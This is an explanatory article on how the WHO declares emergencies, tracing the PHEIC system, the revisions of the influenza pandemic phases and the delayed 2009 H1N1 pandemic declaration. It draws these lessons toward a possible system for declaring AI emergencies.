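# When to declare an emergency: the WHO's pandemic phases and PHEIC system, and what they suggest for AI

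## What is an emergency declaration, and which ones can the WHO make?

An emergency declaration is a formal announcement by an authority that a situation is grave enough to call for extraordinary action. Governments declare emergencies for floods, riots and wars. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, does so for diseases that cross borders. It can declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), which is a legal status under a binding treaty. It also used to announce influenza pandemic phases on a numbered scale, which had no legal force. The WHO has declared nine PHEICs since the treaty came into force in 2007, some after as few as ten laboratory-confirmed cases (Ebola in 2026) and others after more than 17,000 reported cases (mpox in 2022).

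An emergency declaration gives a public answer to a question that the evidence leaves open, though it adds nothing to what scientists know. Health ministers, airlines and charities are not equipped to weigh laboratory results from a distant mining district, and if each tried, they would reach different conclusions at different times. Once the WHO declares an emergency, they can all treat it as a fact, and each knows that the others have heard the declaration too.

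The WHO can declare a PHEIC on limited evidence. On 5 May 2026 it received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where four health workers had died within four days. According to the WHO (2026), the first 20 samples tested negative for the usual Ebola virus, and on 15 May the national laboratory identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative with no licensed vaccine or treatment. The WHO declared a PHEIC the next day. It then knew of 246 suspected cases and ten confirmed ones, eight in the DRC and two in Uganda.

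### The four parts of a declaration

Any system for declaring emergencies has to settle four things: the trigger, the declaring authority, the standard of evidence and the consequences.

The trigger is the condition that calls for a declaration. For a PHEIC, it is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The declaring authority is whoever has the power to decide that the condition is met. For a PHEIC, this is the Director-General, the WHO's elected head.

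People often confuse the trigger, which is what must be true, with the standard of evidence, which is how sure the authority has to be that it is true. The treaty sets no case count and no probability, so the standard is a matter of judgement. In May 2026, eight of 13 early samples had tested positive for Ebola, two travellers with no apparent link had fallen ill in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, and clusters of deaths had appeared across Ituri province. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the virus, but said the pattern pointed to a potentially much larger outbreak than had been detected. By 24 November the DRC had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better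 security and faster research* (2026). Most of those people caught the virus later, so the figures don't prove that Tedros was right in May, but they are what one would expect if he was.

As a consequence of the 2026 declaration, the WHO advised the two affected countries to open emergency operation centres, screen departing travellers and keep contacts of patients from travelling abroad for 21 days. It advised neighbouring countries to prepare, and all other countries to keep their borders open.

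A system for declaring an artificial intelligence (AI) emergency would need the same four parts, but nobody has yet agreed even on the trigger.

### An agency that depends on its members

Governments set up the WHO in 1948, and almost every country has joined it at some point. Delegates from member countries meet each year as the World Health Assembly, which sets policy and elects the Director-General. As *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* explains, the Assembly can also adopt regulations to stop disease spreading between countries, and the power to declare a PHEIC comes from one set of these.

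The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of experts to advise on each event, but the decision belongs to the Director-General alone. In July 2022 nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six favoured it, and Tedros declared one anyway. In May 2026 he declared an emergency before convening a committee.

On paper this is a remarkable power for one international official, but the WHO has modest means to back it up. It can give emergency aid only when a government requests or accepts it. Much of its money comes from member states, through dues and voluntary contributions, so a declaration may embarrass governments that fund the agency. The WHO also relies on these governments for the case counts and samples that a declaration is based on. The 2026 declaration opens with thanks to the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness". The thanks matter because a government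 that reports an outbreak can expect to lose trade and tourists.

### From a list of diseases to any serious event

International rules on epidemics go back to 1851, when a group of mostly European states met in Paris to discuss quarantine against cholera and other diseases. The WHO's first regulations, in 1951, covered six diseases. The World Health Assembly revised them in 1969 and renamed them the International Health Regulations (IHR). After smallpox was eradicated, they applied only to cholera, plague and yellow fever.

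*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) describes other weaknesses besides the short list. The WHO could use only the information that governments gave it. It had no quick way to investigate a suspected outbreak, and governments that feared economic damage often failed to report outbreaks. Work on new regulations began in 1995 and took ten years.

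Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which spread between 2002 and 2004, showed why the revision of the 1969 rules needed to be finished. The first patients fell ill in China in mid-November 2002, and the first report reached the WHO on 10 February 2003, according to *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The 1969 rules did not require China to report SARS, because they covered only listed diseases and SARS was new.

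The Assembly adopted the new IHR on 23 May 2005, and they came into force in June 2007. They cover any event that may amount to a PHEIC, whatever its source, including a chemical leak or a deliberate release. National officials ask whether the event's impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel and trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO, according to *Global Public Health Security*. Officials have 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify the WHO. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as charities or the internet, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must respond within 24 hours. Baker and Fidler thought the move from a list to an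 assessment of risk was possibly the new rules' most important advance in surveillance.

The 2005 rules still include a short list of diseases. States must notify the WHO at once of even a single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. The Director-General must then decide whether to declare a PHEIC, though some accounts wrongly say that one such case automatically counts as one.

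### Guidance and law

The influenza phases developed separately, from the WHO's advice to countries on preparing for a pandemic. They differ from the PHEIC system in nearly every way.

| | Influenza pandemic phases | PHEIC |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Binding treaty (IHR 2005) |
| Covers | New influenza viruses | Any disease event, from any source |
| Form | A scale of numbered steps | Yes or no |
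| Trigger | How far the virus has advanced towards or into a pandemic | An extraordinary event that puts other states at risk and may need a coordinated response |
| Declaring authority | Director-General | Director-General |
| Consequences | Countries could tie their own influenza plans to each step | Temporary recommendations, which do not bind states |

In 2009 the WHO used the pandemic phases and the PHEIC system at the same time. When Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the new H1N1 influenza a PHEIC in April, the phase scale was at 3, and the WHO did not announce a pandemic until June.

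In 2024 the Assembly adopted amendments that created a higher class of PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency", which applies only to communicable diseases. The amendments took effect in September 2025. No Director-General has yet declared a pandemic emergency, and Tedros found in May 2026 that the Ebola outbreak did not meet the definition.

Neither the phases nor a PHEIC can force a state to act. The IHR do bind states in other ways, such as in what they must report, but the recommendations that come with a PHEIC are only advice. A government can do nothing. If it goes beyond the recommendations by restricting trade or travel, it must inform the WHO within 48 hours but can keep the restrictions in place. COVID-19 became a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, but *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that most of the world paid little attention until mid-March, when the Director-General called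 it a pandemic. That is a little too sweeping, since several Asian governments had acted in January. Still, it is odd that the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning in the IHR at the time, drew more attention than the formal declaration six weeks earlier.

### The nine declarations

The following list is complete to early December 2026. The intervals run from the first notification of the outbreak, where there was one.

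| Event | Declared | First notification | Time to declaration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 13 April 2009, to the US disease agency (CDC) | 12 days | Ended August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | No single outbreak | Not applicable | In force |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | March 2014 | More than 4 months | Ended March 2016 |
| Zika and associated microcephaly | 1 February 2016 | October 2015, of the rise in microcephaly in Brazil | About 3 months | Ended November 2016 |
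| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 July 2019 | 1 August 2018 | 11½ months | Ended June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 31 December 2019 | 30 days | Ended May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide | 23 July 2022 | 7 May 2022 | 11 weeks | Ended May 2023 |
| Mpox, Africa | 14 August 2024 | No single notification; epidemic under way since 2023 | Not applicable | Ended September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | 16 May 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 11 days | In force |

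Two of the nine are still in force. The first is the polio emergency, which is more than twelve years old. Its "temporary" recommendations come up for review every three months, and the Director-General extended them again after the committee's 45th meeting, in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The second is the Ebola emergency of 2026. The Director-General determined on 18 November that it continued, a day after the committee's third meeting, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

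Sources differ by a day on two of the dates. Some accounts put the H1N1 declaration on 26 April. The WHO's outbreak notice dates the 2026 declaration to 16 May, while its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 17 May.

The intervals need to be read with more care than the dates. Polio has no interval because it was an old disease in decline that had begun to spread across borders again. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* recounts that the committee assessed it in April 2014 and the declaration followed in May. The H1N1 interval starts with a report to a national agency, while the COVID-19 interval starts when the WHO first heard of the disease. Every interval starts when somebody told the authorities, by which time people were already infected. *Characteristics of and Public Health Emergency Responses to COVID-19 and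 H1N1 Outbreaks* dates Wuhan's first confirmed case to 8 December 2019 and the first hospital report to local officials to 26 December. In Ituri, the first known patient developed symptoms on 24 April 2026, eleven days before the WHO heard of the outbreak.

Even allowing generously for all this, the intervals vary widely, and the shortest and longest were both for Ebola outbreaks in the same part of the DRC. The virus may explain part of the difference. Responders had a vaccine against the Zaire strain, which caused the earlier outbreak, but none against Bundibugyo, which caused the later one. However, the definition of a PHEIC does not depend on whether a vaccine exists, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

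### Two ways to be wrong

An authority can raise a false alarm by declaring an emergency when there is none, or miss an emergency by failing to declare it. A late declaration counts as a missed emergency until it is made. The two errors harm different people. A false alarm hurts the trade and tourism of the country that reported the outbreak, pulls staff and money away from other diseases, and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. A missed emergency leads to infections and deaths that earlier action might have prevented. Unless the evidence improves, an authority can make one error less often only by making the other more often.

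The IHR deal with this partly by separating notification from declaration. Notification is deliberately oversensitive. In 2004 British investigators tried a draft of the notification questions on 30 events from the 2003 surveillance bulletin for England and Wales. Twelve would have been reportable, including every one that the investigators considered a potential PHEIC. Baker and Fidler accepted that, with such a design, the WHO will not declare a PHEIC for most of the events that states notify. That seems sensible, because an unnecessary notification takes up some officials' time, whereas an unnecessary declaration is public and hard to take back. The Director-General therefore has to make the difficult choice between the two errors.

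It can be hard to say afterwards which error, if any, someone made. A list of declarations doesn't include missed emergencies. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that spread from Saudi Arabia, reached more than 24 countries and had killed 876 people by May 2020, but the WHO never declared it a PHEIC. Most cases arose in hospitals, with little sustained spread outside them. Whether the WHO missed an emergency depends on how much weight one gives to the deaths and to the pattern of spread.

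False alarms are no easier to identify, because an outbreak that fades after a declaration may have faded because of it. Luck also affects how people judge a declaration. If the Ituri outbreak had stopped at 300 cases, many people would now call the May 2026 declaration an overreaction, even though the Director-General would have had the same evidence when he made it.

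## How did the pandemic phases work, and what did each revision change?

For each pandemic phase, unlike for a PHEIC, the WHO specified in advance how far a new influenza virus had to get, so that governments could build plans around the phases. It published the phases in 1999 and revised them in 2005, 2009 and 2013 (the last as interim guidance, finalised in 2017). The revisions went back and forth on whether a phase should depend on what officials can observe or on how much danger they think there is, and on whether the severity of the illness should count.

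The table gives the condition for each step, slightly shortened. A subtype, such as H5N1, is a family of influenza viruses named after its surface proteins. A WHO region is one of the agency's six groups of member countries.

| Version | Step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Phase 0 | No report of a new subtype |
| | Phase 0, preparedness level 1 | A new subtype found in one person, with no clear evidence of spread |
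| | Phase 0, preparedness level 2 | Two or more confirmed human infections, but doubt about whether the virus spreads readily between people |
| | Phase 0, preparedness level 3 | Clear person-to-person spread in the general population, with at least one outbreak lasting over two weeks in one country |
| | Phase 1 (pandemic begins) | Several outbreaks in at least one country, spread to other countries, and signs that serious illness and death are likely in at least one group of people |
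| | Phase 2 | Epidemics in multiple countries, spreading region by region |
| | Phase 3 | Outbreaks no longer growing where they began, but continuing elsewhere |
| | Phase 4 | A second or later wave |
| | Phase 5 | Influenza back to nearly normal levels, and widespread immunity |
| 2005 | Phase 1 | No new subtype in people; low risk from any virus in animals |
| | Phase 2 | No new subtype in people, but a substantial risk of human disease from a virus in animals |
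| | Phase 3 | Human infection with a new subtype, but no spread between people, or at most rare spread to a close contact |
| | Phase 4 | Small clusters with limited, highly localised spread between people |
| | Phase 5 | Larger clusters, but spread still localised |
| | Phase 6 (pandemic) | Increased and sustained transmission in the general population |
| 2009 | Phase 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals has infected people |
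| | Phase 2 | A virus circulating in animals has infected people |
| | Phase 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, without enough human-to-human spread to sustain community-level outbreaks |
| | Phase 4 | Verified human-to-human spread that can sustain community-level outbreaks |
| | Phase 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks in two or more countries of one WHO region |
| | Phase 6 (pandemic) | As phase 5, plus sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one country of another region |
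| | Post-peak period | Levels below their peak in most countries with adequate surveillance |
| | Possible new wave | Levels rising again in most of those countries |
| | Post-pandemic period | Levels back to those of seasonal influenza in most of those countries |
| 2013 | Interpandemic | The time between pandemics |
| | Alert | A new subtype identified in people |
| | Pandemic | Global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype |
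| | Transition | A falling global risk, which allows countries to scale down their response |

### 1999: levels for false alarms

The first version of the phases was partly a response to two scares described in WHO's *Influenza Pandemic Plan* (1999). In 1976 a virus similar to one found in American pigs broke out among recruits at a US military camp and killed one of them. The US government began a mass vaccination campaign, but the virus never spread beyond the camp. In 1997 the bird flu virus H5N1 infected people in Hong Kong, and the infections stopped after officials had the chickens in markets and on farms destroyed. The WHO expected closer surveillance to find more cases like these. It therefore set three "preparedness levels" below a pandemic so that it could report a new virus and start precautions without "creating unnecessary panic".

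In 1999, the WHO's criteria for declaring a pandemic included severity. It would declare one only if serious illness and death were likely in some part of the population. Even for preparedness level 3, its task force first had to be satisfied that the virus could cause lung disease or other complications.

### 2005: a judgement of risk

From 2003, H5N1 persisted in Asian poultry and occasionally infected people, often fatally, but did not spread easily among them. The 1999 plan offered little guidance for a threat that neither faded nor grew. The control of SARS in 2003 had also suggested that fast, coordinated action might contain or at least delay a new influenza virus. According to WHO (2005), the revised phases therefore focused on the early stages, when such action could still work. Phases 3, 4 and 5 made up a "pandemic alert period".

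In this period, officials most need to know how close the virus is to spreading freely among people. The usual measure is the basic reproduction number, or R0, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The WHO acknowledged that nobody can calculate R0 in the first days of a cluster, so it offered rough signs instead. A cluster of fewer than 25 cases that lasted less than two weeks suggested an R0 of no more than 0.5, and was an example of phase 4. A cluster of 25 to 50 cases that lasted two to four weeks suggested an R0 between 0.5 and 1, and was an example of phase 5.

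These were only examples. A footnote explained that the distinction between phases 3, 4 and 5 rested on "an assessment of the risk of a pandemic". The WHO might consider the rate of transmission, the place and extent of spread, the severity of illness and the presence of genes from human influenza strains, but it gave these factors no weights. This had some merit, since ten cases of a virus with human influenza genes may be more worrying than thirty cases of one without them. But it also meant that people outside the WHO couldn't tell in advance when the organization would move from one phase to the next.

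The problem became clear in May 2006, when H5N1 infected members of an extended family in North Sumatra, Indonesia. The US government's *Indonesia Situation Update* reported eight infected relatives, seven of whom had died. The first was a woman who sold fruit near a stall with live chickens. The others had spent a long time close to her in a small room while she was very ill. CIDRAP News' *Two generations of spread possible in Indonesia H5N1 cases* (2006) reported that the virus seemed to have passed from one person to a second and then to a third, which WHO officials had never seen H5N1 do.

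The cluster fitted the WHO's examples of two phases. It was small, with limited spread between people, which matched phase 4. But the examples of phase 3 included rare spread to close household contacts, and small clusters in which investigators could not rule out human-to-human spread. Laboratories found no genetic change that would help the virus pass between people, investigators found no cases outside the family, and the WHO stayed at phase 3.

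The choice between phases 3 and 4 also mattered to people far from Sumatra. Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that he was "personally confused" about the difference and knew of companies that had tied parts of their pandemic plans to the move from 3 to 4. Talk of a higher alert also shook financial markets, according to The Communication Initiative's *WHO Refining Guidelines for Pandemic Alert Phases* (2006). A WHO spokeswoman, Maria Cheng, admitted "some confusion" and promised clearer wording.

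Clearer wording alone would not have been enough, because human-to-human spread is a continuum, from a patient who infects one relative to a virus that passes easily through a city. Phase 4 began at a point on that continuum where nothing in particular changes. The WHO was still dealing with this question when it rewrote the scale. Its slides *Pandemic H1N1 2010* (Neira, 2010) list "Why aren't we in phase 4 for H5N1?" among the issues that the 2005 phases had raised.

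### 2009: observable events

The WHO decided in 2007 to update its guidance and published the new version in April 2009, the month of the H1N1 declaration (WHO, 2009). It kept six phases because most national plans already used six, as Neira explained, but it redefined them. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (WHO, 2009) bases the phases on "observable phenomena". Phase 4 starts when investigators have verified that the virus can sustain outbreaks in a community, and later phases depend on how many countries and regions are affected.

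The new boundary between phases 3 and 4 marked a real change in how the virus spreads. A virus that sustains outbreaks in a community has an R0 above 1, whereas the model clusters for phases 4 and 5 in 2005 both had an R0 of 1 or less. The old phases 4 and 5 therefore fell largely within the new phase 3, and the old phase 6 was split among the new phases 4, 5 and 6. Family clusters like the one in Sumatra now clearly belonged in phase 3.

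The new wording also covered viruses that the two earlier versions might have missed. Those versions required a new subtype, whereas the 2009 phases required an animal virus or a mixture of animal and human viruses. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic was an H1N1, and a different H1N1 already circulated as seasonal influenza, so on a literal reading it did not qualify under the earlier versions.

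In exchange, the scale became a weaker measure of danger. The WHO stated that the phases "only loosely correspond to pandemic risk", and described the risk in phases 1 to 3 as unknown. It still assigned actions to the later phases. At phase 4, the affected country would try to contain the virus while others prepared. At phases 5 and 6, each affected country would carry out its national pandemic plan. Two urgent decisions did not depend on the phases. The WHO could help a country with containment before announcing phase 4, and it could begin deciding on a pandemic vaccine without waiting for a phase change.

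Deciding what counted as a community-level outbreak still required judgement. Keiji Fukuda, then the WHO's assistant director-general for health security, said the sign was people falling ill without any clear source of infection. Asked how many such people it would take, he replied, "I can't tell you whether that's 10 people or 100 people", according to CIDRAP News' *WHO* (2009). The count of regions was precise, but it was an odd measure of distance. A virus could spread from Canada to Argentina without raising the alert above phase 5, because both countries are in the Region of the Americas. Thailand and Malaysia share a border but were in different regions, so an outbreak that crossed it could help trigger phase 6.

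### One virus under two schemes

Suppose a new bird flu virus appears in country A. Countries A and B are in the same WHO region, and country C is in another.

| Date | What investigators find | 2005 phase | 2009 phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two farmers in A have caught the virus from their poultry | 3 | 3 |
| 20 March | Twelve people in one village in A have fallen ill within ten days, most likely by infecting one another | 4 | 3 |
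| 3 April | The cluster has reached 40 cases in its fourth week, but is growing slowly, and each chain of infection soon dies out | 5 | 3 |
| 25 April | Thousands of people are ill in A's cities, and most don't know who infected them | 6 | 4 |
| 5 May | The virus is spreading in the same way in B | 6 | 5 |
| 10 May | C has 30 cases, all of them travellers or pupils at one school | 6 | 5 |
| 23 May | The virus is spreading through the wider community in C | 6 | 6 |

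Under the 2005 scheme, the WHO reaches phase 4 five weeks earlier than under the 2009 scheme, and phase 6 four weeks earlier. The 2005 column involves some guesswork, as it would have in reality. A cautious Director-General might have kept the village cluster at phase 3, or stayed at phase 5 while the virus was confined to one country, though phase 6 did not specify a number of countries. The 2009 column leaves less room for argument, except over whether each country has community spread.

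The earlier warning is valuable if the virus goes on to spread. In 2005, the WHO described phase 5 as probably the last chance for a massive international effort to contain a virus. But if the cluster had died out in April, the WHO would have declared phase 5 for a virus that infected 40 people, and the companies that Osterholm knew of would have put their plans into effect for nothing. The 2009 scheme avoids that false alarm by waiting for evidence that the virus can keep spreading, but by then it may be impossible to contain.

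The example omits the number of deaths. Under the 2009 scheme, the phase on each date would be the same whether the virus killed one patient in fifty or one in a million. Under the 2005 scheme, severity could have influenced the choice between phases 3, 4 and 5. Under the 1999 plan, the WHO could have declared a pandemic in early May, when the virus was spreading in a second country, but only if serious illness and death looked likely in at least one group.

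### Should severity have counted?

In 2009 the WHO planned to rate severity separately from the phases, as mild, intermediate or severe, and to update the rating as evidence came in. Fukuda told reporters in May that the phases described how widely the disease had spread, and that severity was "a different characteristic".

One reason to keep spread and severity separate is that officials can measure spread sooner. To show that a virus is spreading in a community, investigators need to find enough infected people with no known source. To show how deadly it is, they need to know what share of all infected people die. Early in an outbreak, doctors mostly see the sickest patients, which makes the virus look deadlier than it is, but some of those patients have yet to die, which makes it look less deadly. WHO's *Assessing the severity of an influenza pandemic*, published on 11 May 2009, reported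 that H1N1 caused very mild illness in otherwise healthy people everywhere except Mexico, where WHO did not yet fully understand the outbreak.

Severity can also change. The 1918 pandemic began mildly and returned within six months in a much more lethal form. A low severity rating in the first wave could therefore make governments complacent just when they had time to prepare. An article in Time argued on similar grounds against waiting to find out how deadly a disease is before sounding the alarm.

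The WHO's other main reason was that severity varies from place to place. The same virus may cause mild illness in a country with good hospitals and many deaths in one where medicines run short. The WHO spokesman Dick Thompson said severity was something "we really can't set globally" (Medical Xpress, 2009). This argument is weaker, because spread also varies from place to place, and the WHO still set a global phase for it. Thompson's remark is also hard to reconcile with the WHO's guidance from the previous month, which had promised a global assessment of severity. The US government already had its own severity index, based on the share of patients who die. It put a pandemic that killed at least 2% of patients in the highest of five categories, and the 1957 and 1968 pandemics in the second lowest.

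The argument for counting severity is that many governments had tied their pandemic plans to the phase numbers. They had prepared for a very deadly virus, with H5N1 in mind, so a rise in the phase would set off a response designed for a catastrophe even if most patients recovered within a week. Several governments pressed this point on the WHO in May 2009.

Whether a phase should reflect severity depends on its purpose. A phase that describes how far a virus has spread should leave severity out, but one used to decide when governments should act needs to include it, because closing schools may be worthwhile for a virus that kills 2% of patients and foolish for one that kills almost nobody. The 2009 phases served both purposes. In *Definition of pandemic influenza*, a discussion in the WHO's journal, one contributor favoured keeping spread and severity apart and using a separate severity index.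 That seems the better design, but it would have helped in 2009 only if national plans had been tied to the index as well as to the phase.

### 2013: separating national action from the global phase

After the 2009 pandemic, a review committee of outside experts recommended simpler phases and a more flexible response. WHO replaced its 2009 guidance with interim guidance on 3 May 2013, according to its *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management* (2013). In *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), WHO conceded that the 2009 guidance had been "overly rigid" and that countries that had prepared for a severe pandemic seemed unable to adapt to a more moderate one.

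The interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition phases replaced the six numbered ones. They form a continuum. The WHO can move along it quickly or slowly, and can move back if a new virus turns out not to be developing into a pandemic strain. It chooses the phase by assessing the global risk from data on the virus, its spread and the illness it causes. Severity is therefore a factor again, and the phases no longer depend on counts of countries and regions. The new definitions also drop the 2009 wording about animal and mixed viruses and again refer to a new subtype.

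The larger change was that a new WHO phase is no longer supposed to trigger action by governments. Each government should assess the risk in its own country, taking the global assessment into account, and decide for itself what to do. In a Q&A about the revision, the WHO described the global phase as an "average" of the situation in all countries. During the alert phase, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still preparing.

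This helps because a change of phase has no automatic consequences. A country that the virus has not reached does not have to open emergency wards just because two others have outbreaks, and a country with a mild epidemic does not have to carry out a plan written for a deadly one. The WHO can also describe the spread of a virus without setting off thousands of plans at once.

The new approach gives up a clear common signal. Under the older schemes, a ministry or a company could write "at phase 4, do this" and know that others would be acting on the same announcement. A global average is of little use for that. The alert phase is especially uninformative, because a single human case of a new subtype can be enough to start it. The new approach also places the greatest burden on the governments least able to carry it out. The WHO noted that providing clear risk assessments had put health ministries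 under significant strain in 2009, and it now relies on those ministries to assess the risk for themselves. The agency is also harder to hold to account. In 2009 anyone with the case reports could argue that the conditions for phase 6 had been met, but nobody can do the same with a condition as loose as "global spread".

The WHO kept a "declaration of a pandemic", separate from both the pandemic phase and a PHEIC, which the Director-General may make while a new influenza subtype is spreading. This declaration can still have automatic consequences, because regulators and the parties to contracts can tie their own arrangements to it. The guidance gives no measurable condition for making the declaration, and states only that it should be based on a risk assessment and "appropriate to the situation".

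## Why was the 2009 influenza pandemic not declared until June?

The WHO declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, probably about two weeks after the new H1N1 virus had met the written condition for one. In April the WHO had raised its alert from phase 3 to phase 5 within three days. It then stayed at phase 5 for six weeks, largely because member governments feared the consequences of declaring phase 6, a pandemic. By July critics had begun to complain that the WHO had declared a pandemic too readily.

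The table lists each decision with the spread that the WHO knew of. Most of the figures come from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. The count for 26 May comes from Katz's *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (2009), and the count for 11 June comes from Chan's *Transcript of statement by Margaret Chan, Director-General of the World Health Organization* (2009).

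| Date in 2009 | Decision | Spread known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Chan declares a PHEIC but stays at phase 3 | Nearly 1,000 mostly unconfirmed cases in Mexico; seven confirmed cases in California and Texas |
| 27 April | Phase 4 | Confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and Britain as well |
| 29 April | Phase 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries, with community spread in Mexico and the United States |
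| 18 May | None; the World Health Assembly opens | 8,722 confirmed cases in North America, 129 in Japan, 103 in Spain, 102 in Britain and one in Australia |
| 26 May | None | About 13,000 cases in 46 countries |
| 5 June | None; the Emergency Committee discusses severity | Continuing infections in the north, and reports of activity in Australia and South America |
| 11 June | Phase 6 | Nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries |

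In April the WHO acted before the evidence was complete. On 25 April the Emergency Committee wanted more information before it would advise phase 4. Two days later it agreed to the change despite remaining gaps in the data. On 29 April Chan consulted only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. They agreed that the virus had technically already reached phase 5, and she announced phase 5 that evening. The WHO review later criticised her for not inviting the whole committee to discuss it.

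### When was the condition for phase 6 met?

By the end of April the virus was spreading in communities in two countries in the Americas, so the only remaining requirement for Phase 6 was sustained community-level outbreaks in one country in any other region.

Japan was the first candidate. Its confirmed cases rose from 4 to 129 over the weekend of 16 and 17 May, according to CIDRAP's *WHO is urged to go slow on declaring pandemic* (2009). Most of the new patients were high school students in Hyogo and Osaka who had not been abroad, according to CBS News' *Nations Urge Caution Over Flu Response*. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials urge WHO to change swine flu alert criteria* nevertheless quoted the WHO spokesman Dick Thompson as telling reporters that the agency did not see "sustained community spread" in Japan, Spain or Britain. That doubt was reasonable on 18 May, because officials can often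 trace an outbreak among pupils, the Japanese authorities had closed more than 1,000 schools to stop this one, and a single weekend was too short to show whether the spread would last.

The doubt was harder to defend a week later, when several countries outside North America had reported sizable numbers of cases. Their governments attributed these to infected travellers, but Katz, a health policy researcher at George Washington University, judged in late May that rising counts made sustained spread in some of these countries "almost a certainty". She thought further study was needed to determine whether governments had hesitated to admit it.

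Michael Osterholm, the Minnesota expert who had complained about the earlier phases, said on 10 June, "If you look at the science, we were at phase 6 weeks ago" (Cheng and Jordans, *WHO gets ready declare a swine flu pandemic*, 2009). He put the delay down to "politics and risk communication". By then there were hundreds of cases in Japan, Australia and Europe.

The earliest defensible date for phase 6 is about 18 May, and the most likely date is in the last week of May. Osterholm therefore seems to have been right, but the exact date can't be determined because the WHO had never specified how many untraceable cases count as community spread.

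The WHO also relied on case reports from governments that had a stake in whether it declared a pandemic. Britain led the calls for caution in May, and its Health Protection Agency still insisted in June that the virus was not spreading in British communities. But three Greek students had caught it in Britain and taken it home, according to Cheng and Jordans, and outside health officials said Britain wasn't looking very hard for cases. On 10 June Britain reported another 75 infections, bringing its total to 750. This doesn't show that British officials hid cases, but a government that doesn't want a declaration has little reason to look for evidence that would support one.

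### The World Health Assembly of May 2009

The WHO's member states met in Geneva from 18 to 22 May. Britain, China, Japan, Mexico and others urged the WHO to be cautious about phase 6, and New Zealand and Switzerland backed them. The United States did not take a position. Countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had made a similar request at an earlier meeting.

The British health secretary, Alan Johnson, argued that a pandemic declaration should reflect how severe the disease was as well as how far it had spread. He asked for a more flexible approach than what he called a "mechanistic process". Chan told the delegates, "I will follow your instructions carefully", and specifically mentioned the criteria for phase 6, according to CIDRAP. Johnson denied that he was interfering and said the choice would remain with the WHO and its experts. It formally did, but Chan had promised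 to follow the delegates' instructions on the criteria, so the decision was no longer wholly hers.

On 22 May the WHO's Keiji Fukuda announced that the agency would rework the criteria it had published only four weeks earlier. He said it would look for events that signified a substantial increase in the risk of harm to people, as Branswell reported in *WHO under pressure from member states to rewrite pandemic requirement* (2009).

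Outside experts disagreed about the rethink. David Fidler, the international lawyer who had written about the new IHR with Baker, called it prudent, because governments might use a declaration to justify harmful measures that had no health benefit. Osterholm also welcomed it at the time, despite his later criticism. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, thought governments had "panic panic", an irrational fear that their own people could not cope. He would have preferred to add phases for more severe pandemics rather than change the meaning of "pandemic".

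Fidler's worry had some basis. Egypt had slaughtered pigs on a large scale, several countries had stopped buying North American pork although pork did not transmit the virus, and some had quarantined North American travellers whether or not they had been exposed. But governments did all this while the WHO was at phase 5 or below, so staying below phase 6 probably did little to restrain them. By 11 June, Chan could report that countries were lifting such bans.

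On 26 May, Fukuda gave the WHO's case for waiting. When reporters asked why it was so reluctant to move, he replied, "what is to be gained by going to another phase?" He said the moves to phases 4 and 5 had focused attention and brought in resources, but many countries were already responding appropriately. Another move without a clear change in the world situation could cause extra work, some panic and some cynicism, according to CIDRAP's *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases* (2009).

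This is a sensible way to decide whether to sound an alarm, but the WHO had told governments that the phases recorded how far a virus had spread. The usefulness of an announcement should therefore not have affected whether phase 6 had been reached. Fukuda also required stronger evidence than the written condition did. He said that very large outbreaks elsewhere, like those in Mexico or the United States, could be enough for phase 6, but the condition did not require outbreaks that large.

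### What phase 6 would set off

The national plans tied to the phases assumed a virus like H5N1, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. By 18 May, H1N1 had killed 76 of 8,829 confirmed patients, yet declaring phase 6 could lead to quarantines, school closures and travel restrictions. Mexico had already virtually shut down its economy for several days. Its health minister, José Ángel Córdova, said that people didn't understand the phase numbers and assumed that a higher number meant things had got worse.

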